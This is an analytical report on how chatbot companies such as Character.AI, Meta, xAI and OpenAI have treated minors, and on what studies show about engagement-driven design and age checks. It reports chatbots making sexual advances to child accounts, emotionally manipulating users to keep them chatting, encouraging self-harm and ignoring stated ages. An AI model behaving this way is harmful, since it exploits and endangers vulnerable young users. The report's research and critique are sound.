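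After the Reuters report in August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and it later restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters, steps it could evidently have taken before the report.

### xAI's companions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, entered the market after ChatGPT was already well established, so it had a strong reason to offer something its rivals didn't. In July 2025, it added animated companions to its Grok app, first for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious young woman in the style of Japanese animation. Users raised an affection score by talking to her, and at higher levels she became more sexual. Replika, Linky and Paradot have similar relationship levels.

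Apple's App Store rated Grok for ages 12 and over when Ani appeared. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, asked xAI to remove the character. Apple bases its ratings on developers' answers to a questionnaire about their apps' content, so xAI was at least partly responsible for the rating. A low rating can bring in more users, because an app rated 17+ is hidden on phones where parents have set a lower age limit. But xAI could also have ended up with the rating by adding a sexual character to Grok without updating its answers. The subscription was a bigger obstacle than the rating for most 12-year-olds.

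The Washington Post's February 2026 account of how xAI made these choices relied largely on former employees and others familiar with the company. It reported that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok, while the company relaxed its limits on sexual material. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people. OpenAI, by comparison, used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o alone.

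Judging Ani by seconds of use has the weakness that Kleinberg and colleagues identified in session length. The measure doesn't distinguish an adult who enjoys the fiction from a lonely 15-year-old who can't stop. With two or three people working on safety, xAI would also have had few staff to look for the difference.

The Post's article appeared weeks after a scandal in which people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. X, the social network that xAI owns, responded in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and it restricted the editing of pictures of real people. That response addressed images and didn't explain why the app that included Ani had been open to 12-year-olds.

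### How good is the evidence of a commercial motive?

| Decision | Main evidence | Link to a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI launches quickly | Founder's recorded interviews | Stated by the founder |
| Character.AI relies on self-declared ages | Kentucky's complaint and company announcements | Coincides with rapid growth |
| Meta permits romantic chats with minors | Document that Meta confirmed | Document gives no reason |
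| Meta declines a parental off switch | Employees' messages in a court case | Attributed to Zuckerberg, reason unclear |
| Meta loosens limits on its characters | Unnamed sources, partly supported by messages | Direct if the sources are right; Meta disputes it |
| xAI pursues time spent and relaxes sexual limits | Unnamed former employees | Direct if the sources are right |
| xAI's app is rated 12+ | Public app listing | Coincides with a push for users |

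The document that Meta confirmed is the strongest evidence that a company knowingly permitted something unsuitable for children, but it reveals almost nothing about why. Shazeer gave a business reason in interviews, and nobody disputes the quotes, but he was explaining the speed of the launch and wasn't asked about minors.

Unnamed employees often know the most about motive because they were present when decisions were made. But they may resent a former employer, and outsiders can't question them or see what they left out. The claims about Meta deserve more confidence than those about xAI because two news organisations reported similar pressure from Zuckerberg, and some of the court messages are consistent with those reports. For xAI, a published internal target for user active seconds, or an email linking Ani to that target, would resolve much of the uncertainty about motive.

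A plaintiff's summary is the weakest kind of evidence here. Kentucky's lawyers chose which conversations to quote in their complaint, and they got the order of events at Google wrong. The complaint is still useful where it reproduces interviews, emails or dated announcements that others can check.

Sworn evidence would be most useful for establishing why the companies admitted minors. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the chief executive, Colin Adams, has described the company's finances in a declaration made under penalty of perjury. The declaration is good evidence that the company was short of money in 2026, but it doesn't show why other executives made a decision about age checks in 2022.

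The lack of a document showing a commercial motive is weaker evidence of innocence for Character.AI than it would be for Meta. Meta had to write a rule before its staff could apply it, so a record existed for Reuters to find. Character.AI let minors in by not checking ages, which a company can do without anyone proposing it or writing down a reason. Records showing that managers rejected a proposed age check would be much more informative, especially if they included an estimate of how many users the company would lose by adding one.

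## Does engagement-driven design harm young people?

Evidence about companies' motives doesn't settle whether chatbots have harmed young users, because a company's reasons for building a feature don't determine whether it hurts people. Studies of the harm itself differ in what they can prove.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and case reports | What happened to particular people | How often it happens, and whether it would have happened anyway |
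| Tests with accounts posing as minors | What a product will write to a child | How often real children see it, and how it affects them |
| Surveys and usage records | Who uses chatbots heavily, and how they are doing | Whether the chatbot made them better or worse |
| Randomised experiments | Whether a chatbot or a feature causes a change | Whether the result holds for other ages, products and periods |

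### Individual cases

About two-thirds of American teenagers have used a chatbot, so we would expect about two-thirds of almost any group of troubled teenagers to have used one, even if chatbots had no effect on them. Cases such as Adam Raine's are more informative than usage rates because transcripts can show whether a chatbot answered dangerously, though they can't show how he would have fared without it.

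Researchers cited by JCOTS examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it almost 10% of the time. These people took part because something had gone wrong, so the rates are probably much worse than those for ordinary users. The findings are still good evidence that chatbots can fail repeatedly in long conversations.

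Another team read 318 posts that self-described teenagers had written in a Reddit forum about Character.AI. In many posts, use began as emotional support or creative play, which could escalate into obsessive use, lost sleep, falling grades and isolation. Teenagers whose use causes no problems have little reason to post about it, so the forum can't show how common such problems are.

### Testing Character.AI with children's accounts

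*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a report by the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action, describes a test that the group ran in 2025 with another group, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten characters that would appeal to someone of that age and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, then continued with the 26 that offered their own ideas and asked questions.

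In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful interactions |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The researchers counted each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction, whatever its length, and used their own judgement to decide what was harmful. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's media use, helped them sort the replies into categories. The categories group very different behaviours. Emotional manipulation, for instance, includes both characters that claimed to be human and characters that said they felt abandoned while the child was away. ParentsTogether Action published the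 transcripts, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

A typical child might not meet harmful replies at the same rate. The researchers spent about three-quarters of their time with the 26 most responsive characters, and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. They also give no total number of replies, so the 669 could be a small or a large share. But every account was registered as a minor's, and adult characters made sexual advances even though the researchers stated the child's age within the first five minutes. The test, done before Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, shows that the company's protections for teenagers were failing months after it announced them.

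This research provides weaker evidence about engagement. When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages urging them to come back, and the adults themselves felt some compulsion to keep going. But Character.AI also let users write the characters and encouraged role play, either of which could produce bad replies even without training for engagement.

In the earlier-mentioned study of how 25 chatbots responded to simulated adolescent crises, general assistants referred the user to a specific source of help 73% of the time, compared with 11% for companion apps. The type of product evidently matters, but this is only limited evidence about engagement-driven design because companion apps differ from assistants in several ways at once. For example, fewer of them had explicit policies on self-harm.

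Parents and experts also disagree about what harm looks like. In their main interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from Character.AI chats donated by users aged 13 to 21. Parents tended to call a chat high-risk as soon as one worrying thing appeared, such as flirtation or a mention of suicide, while the experts looked at repetition and duration. Both groups saw benefits in some chats, including practice for real relationships.

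ParentsTogether Action counted single replies, which is closer to the parents' approach. This works for sexual messages to a 12-year-old, since even one is too many, but it works badly for dependence, which develops over weeks. The researchers spent under two hours on average with even the characters they kept.

### The study by OpenAI and MIT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use in adults. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both halves of the project. In one half, software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence, without any person reading them. The team also collected 4,076 survey responses, including 1,743 from "power users", who had at some point been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature.

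Even among about 6,000 power users, most conversations contained few emotional signs. The signs appeared regularly only among the most emotional tenth of users, a few of whom showed them in more than half of their conversations. A minority of survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other half, a trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Their average age was 40. Each agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The researchers instructed the engaging voice to be more expressive and responsive, a much milder intervention than training a model to prolong conversations.

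The table compares the voice versions with text at the end of the month. Loneliness is measured on a four-point scale and dependence on a five-point scale. Lower is better for every outcome.

| Version | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

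People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 42% longer each day than people given text, and did slightly better on all three outcomes. A more engaging chatbot is therefore not necessarily more harmful.

However, Fang and colleagues held daily usage time constant when they calculated these differences, so they were in effect comparing people who had talked for equally long. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, the calculation leaves out that harm. To test engagement design, researchers need to compare everyone who received each version, however long they used it.

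Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The researchers randomised the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link between time and loneliness is a correlation and doesn't show that longer use made people lonelier.

Correlations of this kind can be large even when chatbots have no effect on their users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely and that using chatbots doesn't change this. Half of the lonely teenagers become heavy users because they have nobody else to talk to, compared with a tenth of the others. A survey would then find that 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) were lonely, compared with 100 of the other 820 teenagers (12%).

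Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes part of this problem but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, both because of the breakup. Causation could also run both ways, if lonely people turn to the chatbot and then spend less time with friends who might have helped.

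The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks. The results also don't show how a 14-year-old would react.

### A year with companion apps

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later, but people who were still using chatbots heavily at the second survey had slightly lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person.

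Zhang's team attributes a very small drop in wellbeing to sustained use. A person whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average at the start ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through this effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and a difference of 0.03 would be too small to notice in any one person.) The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so the pattern they attribute to companions displacing human contact could also arise if people lost touch with friends first and then turned to a chatbot.

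The sample also changed, because almost 63% of participants didn't return, and those who dropped out tended to be heavier users with higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't recover how the missing people would have answered. Character.AI may also have changed its models and rules during the study, and the researchers had no access to records of such changes.

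### Studies of minors

The evidence on minors is thinner still. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and found mostly surveys taken at a single point in time. These link chatbot use to depression, anxiety and other problems, but can't show which came first.

One study in the review followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence on AI did not predict worsening mental health. Distressed teenagers turned to AI mainly for escape and social connection. These results are evidence against the idea that dependence on chatbots is a major cause of teenage distress. But this is one study in one country, and it measured dependence on AI in general, so it can't rule out harm from a particular app trained to hold attention.

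What people use chatbots for also seems to matter. Nagata and colleagues report that poor mental health is associated mainly with social and emotional use. People who use AI for learning do no worse than others, and in some studies do better, although much of that evidence comes from university students.

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports one of the few experiments with minors. The researchers showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two versions of a short chat about being ignored in a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the transparent version, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings.

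| Young people's rating, out of 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Among the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents chose the transparent chatbot twice as often as their children did. The gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust but wasn't statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful.

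The experiment shows that a few changes of wording can make a 13-year-old feel closer to a chatbot. It doesn't show that the closeness is harmful, because participants only read the chats. The more worrying result is that adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, by five to six points on scales where most people score between 40 and 60. That fits the Chinese finding. Warm chatbots attract vulnerable teenagers, so their users would look unwell in a survey even if the chatbots were harmless. It also means that a failure in such a product is more likely to affect someone who is already struggling.

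### How much time do minors spend?

Most minors use chatbots so little that large effects on the average user are unlikely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,488 American minors whose parents had installed a monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 32% used an AI app on their devices. Half of those users averaged less than about 11 seconds a day. The mean was 2.4 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

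These figures are much lower than the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding that minors who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour with it, but the two measure different things. Maheux and colleagues averaged over all days, including those without use, and mostly counted time spent typing, which leaves out time spent reading long replies. Use has also grown since early 2025. Both sources are consistent with a large group who rarely use chatbots and a small group who use them a lot. Seven of the 17 most common apps in the device data were companion apps, led by PolyBuzz and Character.AI.

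### Evidence of benefit

Many young people say chatbots help them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found in a national survey that a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 13% in a similar survey in early 2025. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that this amounts to about 8.2 million people, most of whom found the advice helpful, and that nearly two-thirds had told nobody they were using chatbots this way.

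The alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, the paper on that earlier survey, reports that 18% of 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. For some of them, a mediocre chatbot might be better than nothing. But young users' own ratings are weak evidence of this, because people in the sycophancy experiments readily approved of a chatbot that agreed with them.

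*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) offers better evidence of a short-term benefit. In a week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots built to treat mental illness, in which depression and anxiety improved after two months but the benefit had become negligible by three months.

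Teenagers also describe practical gains. In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, nearly 40% of those who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with AI to real relationships. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes the opposite possibility, which could affect the same teenager at another time. A teenager who takes a problem to a chatbot may avoid a difficult conversation with a friend or parent and miss the chance to learn from it, which the researchers call "relational displacement".

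### What would settle the question?

JCOTS found little population-wide evidence that design features cause harm. But it also reported in August 2026 that evidence linking chatbot use to harm was growing, and that researchers were beginning to agree that design meant to maximise engagement is a concern. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider research, similarly reports that dependence and displacement are documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has measured their effect on the population.

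JCOTS argued that extreme harm to some users justifies action while research continues, as it has with other unsafe products. That argument is reasonable for failures such as sexual messages to children, which are harmful whatever the average effect on young users. It is weaker for restricting features such as follow-up questions, which may help more pupils than they hurt.

Existing experiments each answer part of this question. The experiments on manipulative goodbyes measured how long adults stayed but not whether staying hurt them. The three-week trial of sycophancy did track participants' social lives, but they were also all adults.

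To separate the effects of engagement design from those of chatbots in general, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to three groups: one using a chatbot trained to prolong conversations, one using the same model without that training, and one using no chatbot. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of engagement training, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of using a chatbot at all.

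Researchers couldn't ethically give teenagers a product they suspected was harmful. They could instead recruit teenagers who already use such a product and, with their parents' consent, give a random half a version without the engagement training. They would then track sleep, mood and time with friends in both groups for several months.

The hard part of running a trial would be finding the teenagers who are vulnerable. Suppose training a chatbot for engagement lowers wellbeing by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average teenager down to about the 31st percentile, but only in the 2% who use the app most. The average drop across all teenagers would then be 0.01 standard deviations. A trial of ordinary teenagers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, by the usual formula. A trial restricted to the vulnerable 2% would need about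 63 people in each group.

Only the company can readily identify those heavy users and change the reward model behind half of their accounts. It also knows when it altered the chatbot during the trial. A university could build its own companion app, but teenagers would probably not use it the way they use an app their friends are on. Otherwise, outside researchers depend on volunteers. Yu's team, for example, obtained chat logs from 11 young people.

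Companies already do most of what this trial would require, but for other purposes. Chai's retention trials and Meta's A/B tests assign users to groups at random and track them. Adding questions about sleep and loneliness would take little extra work, though Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. Their trial with MIT shows that a company can give outside researchers this kind of access, but OpenAI has published no equivalent trial with teenagers.

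## What does it cost a company to protect minors?

When a company restricts what minors can do with its chatbot, some minors leave or write less. Age-estimation software wrongly classifies some adults as minors, and they may quit rather than prove their age. Checking documents slows sign-up, building a separate version for teenagers can delay a launch, and the company has to pay people to review dangerous conversations. In return, the company may gain the trust of parents and schools and face fewer legal claims.

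### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats

Character.AI came closest to a real experiment in what protecting minors costs a company. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow.

The company began using software to estimate every user's age, partly from their activity on the site. Adults misclassified as minors could prove their age to Persona, a verification firm, for instance with a government ID. *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that minors could still reread old chats, create characters and make videos, though Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, acknowledged that users spent much less of their time on such features. The company also offered minors Stories, which YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes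 as a choose-your-own-adventure format.

Protection already appeared to reduce use. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the number of under-18 users had fallen noticeably after earlier safeguards, such as filtered characters and reports for parents. Some of that fall may have come from teenagers changing the age on their accounts.

The best figures on what happened after the ban come from the company's bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the sworn declaration by Colin Adams, Anand's successor. The table lists his figures alongside older ones, including the audience figure Anand gave in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

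| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (October 2025) | 12 million (undated) |
| Time spent | 100 minutes a month per user (2025) | 120 minutes a day per active user (undated) |
| Monthly advertising income | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
| Monthly subscription income | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August 2026) |

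If the 12 million is recent, the company lost about 8 million monthly users. Fewer than 10% of the original 20 million had said they were under 18, so declared minors can account for at most a quarter of the fall. The rest would have to be minors who had claimed to be adults, or adults who left for other reasons. It is unclear from the declaration whether its usage figures date from before or after the ban.

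The figures for time can't be compared. If all 12 million monthly users spent 120 minutes a day on the app, they would use it for 43 billion minutes a month, more than 20 times the total Kentucky gave for 2025. Adams's average probably covers only the days when people open the app.

Income grew over a period that included the ban, but the company had just begun selling advertisements in mid-2025 and signed a new advertising deal in March 2026. The ban may have slowed that growth.

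A rough calculation suggests that the ban cost the company little in the short run. In August 2026, the company had revenue of $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per monthly user, and an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million. Its costs were therefore about $14 million, of which 45% went to computing, or roughly 52 cents per user. If two million minors were average users, losing them would reduce monthly revenue by about $0.9 million and save about $1 million in computing. Minors who paid less or chatted more than average would have been even less profitable. The calculation leaves out the subscribers some of them might have become and the growth figures that had once attracted investors.

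WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Anand as saying the ban "wasn't a very hard decision". For some teenagers, it was a loss. One 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots, and another user had turned to the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

People who are that attached to a chatbot are likely to look for a replacement, but the number who did is unknown. They could have moved to PolyBuzz or Talkie, asked ChatGPT to play a character, or opened a new Character.AI account with a false age. Researchers could find out by extending records from monitored phones, like those Maheux and colleagues collected up to April 2025, past the ban. If most of the teenagers went to an app with weaker safeguards, Character.AI gave up the users without making them safer.

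The ban also did little to address claims over past conduct. Kentucky sued two months later, and its Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including Stories. Adams said in the declaration that lawsuits and regulators deterred investors, so the company's earlier lack of protection hurt it financially after it had tightened its rules. But a chief executive in bankruptcy court has some reason to blame outside pressure, and the business was losing money on computing anyway.

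In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families who sued, argues that an age limit doesn't change the incentives behind the design, because adults can be manipulated too. The attorneys general warned that a buyer could also lift the limit. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa reports a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. The offer is less than a dollar per monthly user, and the business loses almost $10 million a month.

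### Meta and the adults-only providers

In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a version with parental controls, which it said parents had asked for. Teenagers kept access to the general Meta AI assistant. Meta staff had pushed for a parental off switch almost two years earlier.

Outsiders can't see how much usage Meta lost, but the cost was probably small. A 15-year-old who can't talk to a character on Instagram may well keep scrolling through the app, where Meta sells ads. The suspension didn't end Meta's legal trouble. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots.

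Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. This policy costs the company little because it sells mainly to businesses and has few teenage users. Common Sense Media rates Claude a moderate risk for young people, ChatGPT 5 a high risk and Grok an unacceptable risk, according to its page on the *Youth AI Safety Institute*. The institute gets part of its funding from industry.

Replika and Nomi are officially for adults, as Claude is, but Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged them an unacceptable risk to minors, so an adults-only rule doesn't explain Claude's better rating. Such a rule saves a company the expense of building a teenage version, but a minor who gets past it ends up using a product designed for adults. Enforcing the rule properly could also mean that a companion app has to turn away some of its most active users.

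### What ChatGPT for Teens includes

OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users and give them a modified ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a version that the company switches on when a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or when its software estimates that the user is under 18. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) adds that it covers free and paid personal plans worldwide. The teen version is the ordinary ChatGPT with added settings, instructions and filters, rather than a separate app or model.

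When pupils ask for finished homework, the teen version steers them towards Study mode, which offers hints and questions. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode, and Quiet Hours, when the teenager can't use the app. They can also receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. The teen version also has break reminders and stricter limits on violent, sexual and romantic content.

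OpenAI also gives up advertising to teenagers. At the earlier estimate of 15 cents a month per free user, excluding the 100 million minors reported to use ChatGPT from advertising would cost about $180 million a year, or less than 0.4% of revenue. OpenAI still keeps the right to train its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed a distinct version for minors but warned that parental controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand or adopt them. Their employer, Common Sense Media, then tested the teen version.

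### How Common Sense Media tested it

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares more than 4,000 prompts, about half from the five weeks before the product's launch and half from late August and September. Adult testers posed as teenagers, mostly on accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, and repeated many of the same prompts after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental-health prompts called for a referral to help. Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 because of five main failures.

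| What OpenAI offered | What testers found |
|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts from more than a dozen new linked accounts, despite explicit disclosures in chats of up to an hour |
| Extra care in a crisis | No hotline, professional or other medical resource in 26% of the replies that needed one |
| Less friend-like behaviour | Replies to personal questions mostly unchanged since before the launch |
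| Help with learning instead of finished homework | All 80 assignments completed with Study mode off, up from about 80% before the launch |
| Age estimation for users who claim to be adults | No switch to the teen version in seven days, even after testers said they were 13 |

On the 201 prompts that called for a referral, the results before and after the launch were mixed.

| Reply included | Before | After |
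|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Reviewers found much of the advice clinically sound. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and didn't directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It still received the organisation's lowest rating, which applies when a product falls short on a severe harm. ChatGPT scored below the required 95% on three of the five severe harms, including suicide and self-harm. The rating therefore mainly reflects ChatGPT missing too many chances to connect a teenager with help.

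OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors. It said that alerts can work only after a parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and later added this to its help pages. That may explain some of the missing alerts, but the testers had linked other accounts for longer. On an account they used for weeks after the launch, 251 prompts warranted a crisis resource and the parent received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. OpenAI also defended a "Show me the answer" button in Study mode, saying it gives teenagers agency over how they learn.

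Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused every difference in the comparison. The organisation also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored replies. These problems matter less for the homework and parental controls, where the failures are easy to check. A teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting "@study" from a message, and escape Quiet Hours by changing the phone's time zone.

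The homework result fits a commercial explanation. A teenager with an essay due tomorrow can try a rival if ChatGPT refuses. A dismissible reminder drives away few users, while a lock could drive away many. OpenAI may also believe that teenagers learn better when they choose to, and Study mode usually guided the pupils who stayed in it.

Business Insider found a similar gap on launch day, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026). Its reporter, posing as a 15-year-old, asked ChatGPT for an essay on *The Crucible*. ChatGPT refused at first, then wrote one after a little pressure. OpenAI replied that the feature was only just rolling out.

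OpenAI also announced some protections before they worked. It announced alerts about eating disorders in August, but they didn't begin until 10 September. OpenAI avoided the cost of a slower launch, but parents who read the announcement could have spent three weeks relying on alerts that didn't exist. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to warn them if their child is in trouble. A company can gain parents' trust as soon as it announces a protection, while outside testers may need weeks to find that it doesn't work.

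A good reputation with schools may also have commercial value, because schools can introduce a product to whole classes at once. OpenAI launched the teen version alongside a partnership with CodeAI, an education organisation, and promoted ChatGPT for Teachers in the same post. It did not estimate what such a reputation is worth.

Some of the test's smaller findings concern engagement. ChatGPT asked a tester which of two replies they preferred, as part of an A/B test, during a conversation in which the tester described hearing voices. It asked for an App Store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. Turning off such requests in a crisis would cost OpenAI almost nothing.

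Follow-up questions can prolong a chat, but removing them also removes some that a doctor would ask. Before the launch, almost every reply to a serious prompt contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% of replies did, though many still ended with an offer to keep helping.

### Recognising a child and acting on it

The fifth failure involves minors who say they are adults, who get none of the teen version's protections unless ChatGPT identifies them as minors. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over more than 160 chats, and talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT sometimes replied that the user was 13 but never turned on the teen version.

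*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found the same gap between recognition and action in five chatbots. The researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations in December 2025 and January 2026, 720 of them in the role of a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11. Some prompts stated an age or school year, while others hinted at it with a spelling mistake, a television programme or a sum from that year's syllabus. After each prompt, they asked the chatbot to guess the user's age and counted the guess as correct if it fell in the right age group.

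| What the chatbot had to go on | Correctly placed under 13 |
|---|---|
| One hint | 19% |
| Six hints in one conversation | 42% |
| One statement of age or school year | 93% |
| Hints followed by statements | 99% |

With six hints, the chatbots placed the five-year-old correctly in 10 of 15 conversations, but the eleven-year-old in only one of 15. Hints work worst close to the age limit, where a company most needs them.

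None of the chatbots blocked a child it had identified. In two of the 720 conversations, the chatbot suggested involving an adult, without mentioning consent. Some chatbots insisted that the user wasn't a child even after the user had given an age, which the researchers call "willful ignorance". Another, less deliberate explanation is that the part of the product that writes replies may have no connection to the part that controls accounts, so it can identify a user as nine but can't block them. A company could connect the two, but it would then take on duties, including legal ones, that it could otherwise say it didn't know it had.

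The researchers used chatbots without logging in, so their results don't test software that analyzes an account over time. OpenAI's software does this, using how long the account has existed, when the person uses it, what they discuss and the age they gave. The Common Sense Media test comes closer to testing such software, though seven days on a new account may have been too short for it to produce a result.

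### Choosing the threshold

Age-estimation software produces a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it treats someone as a minor. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 million of them minors. The error rates here are invented, except for the 12% in the middle row, which matches the rate reported for OpenAI's software in March 2026.

| Policy | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of the teen version |
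|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 30% (30 million) | 1% (9 million) | 11% |
| Flag likely cases | 12% (12 million) | 4% (36 million) | 29% |
| Flag anyone in doubt | 3% (3 million) | 15% (135 million) | 58% |

Under the most protective policy, most people in the teen version are adults, because the chatbot has nine adult users for every minor. Suppose one wrongly flagged adult in ten leaves instead of proving their age, and each one who leaves was worth $20 a year to the company. The three policies then cost $18 million, $72 million and $270 million a year. Moving from the first policy to the second protects 18 million more minors at $3 each a year, and moving to the third protects another 9 million at $22 each.

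A company that expects each unprotected minor to cost it $10 a year in legal claims and lost trust would choose the second policy. At $30 it would choose the third. The software and the harm to each minor it misses are the same in both cases. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but the company would still have to trade one off against the other.

OpenAI promised the third policy in September 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025). That promise is hard to reconcile with accounts that stayed in the adult version after a week of talk about middle school.

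The choice is more expensive for an app with a young adult audience, because a 19-year-old is easier to mistake for a minor than a 45-year-old is. Sherwood News cites estimates from Similarweb, a traffic-tracking firm, that 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors in autumn 2025 were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share.

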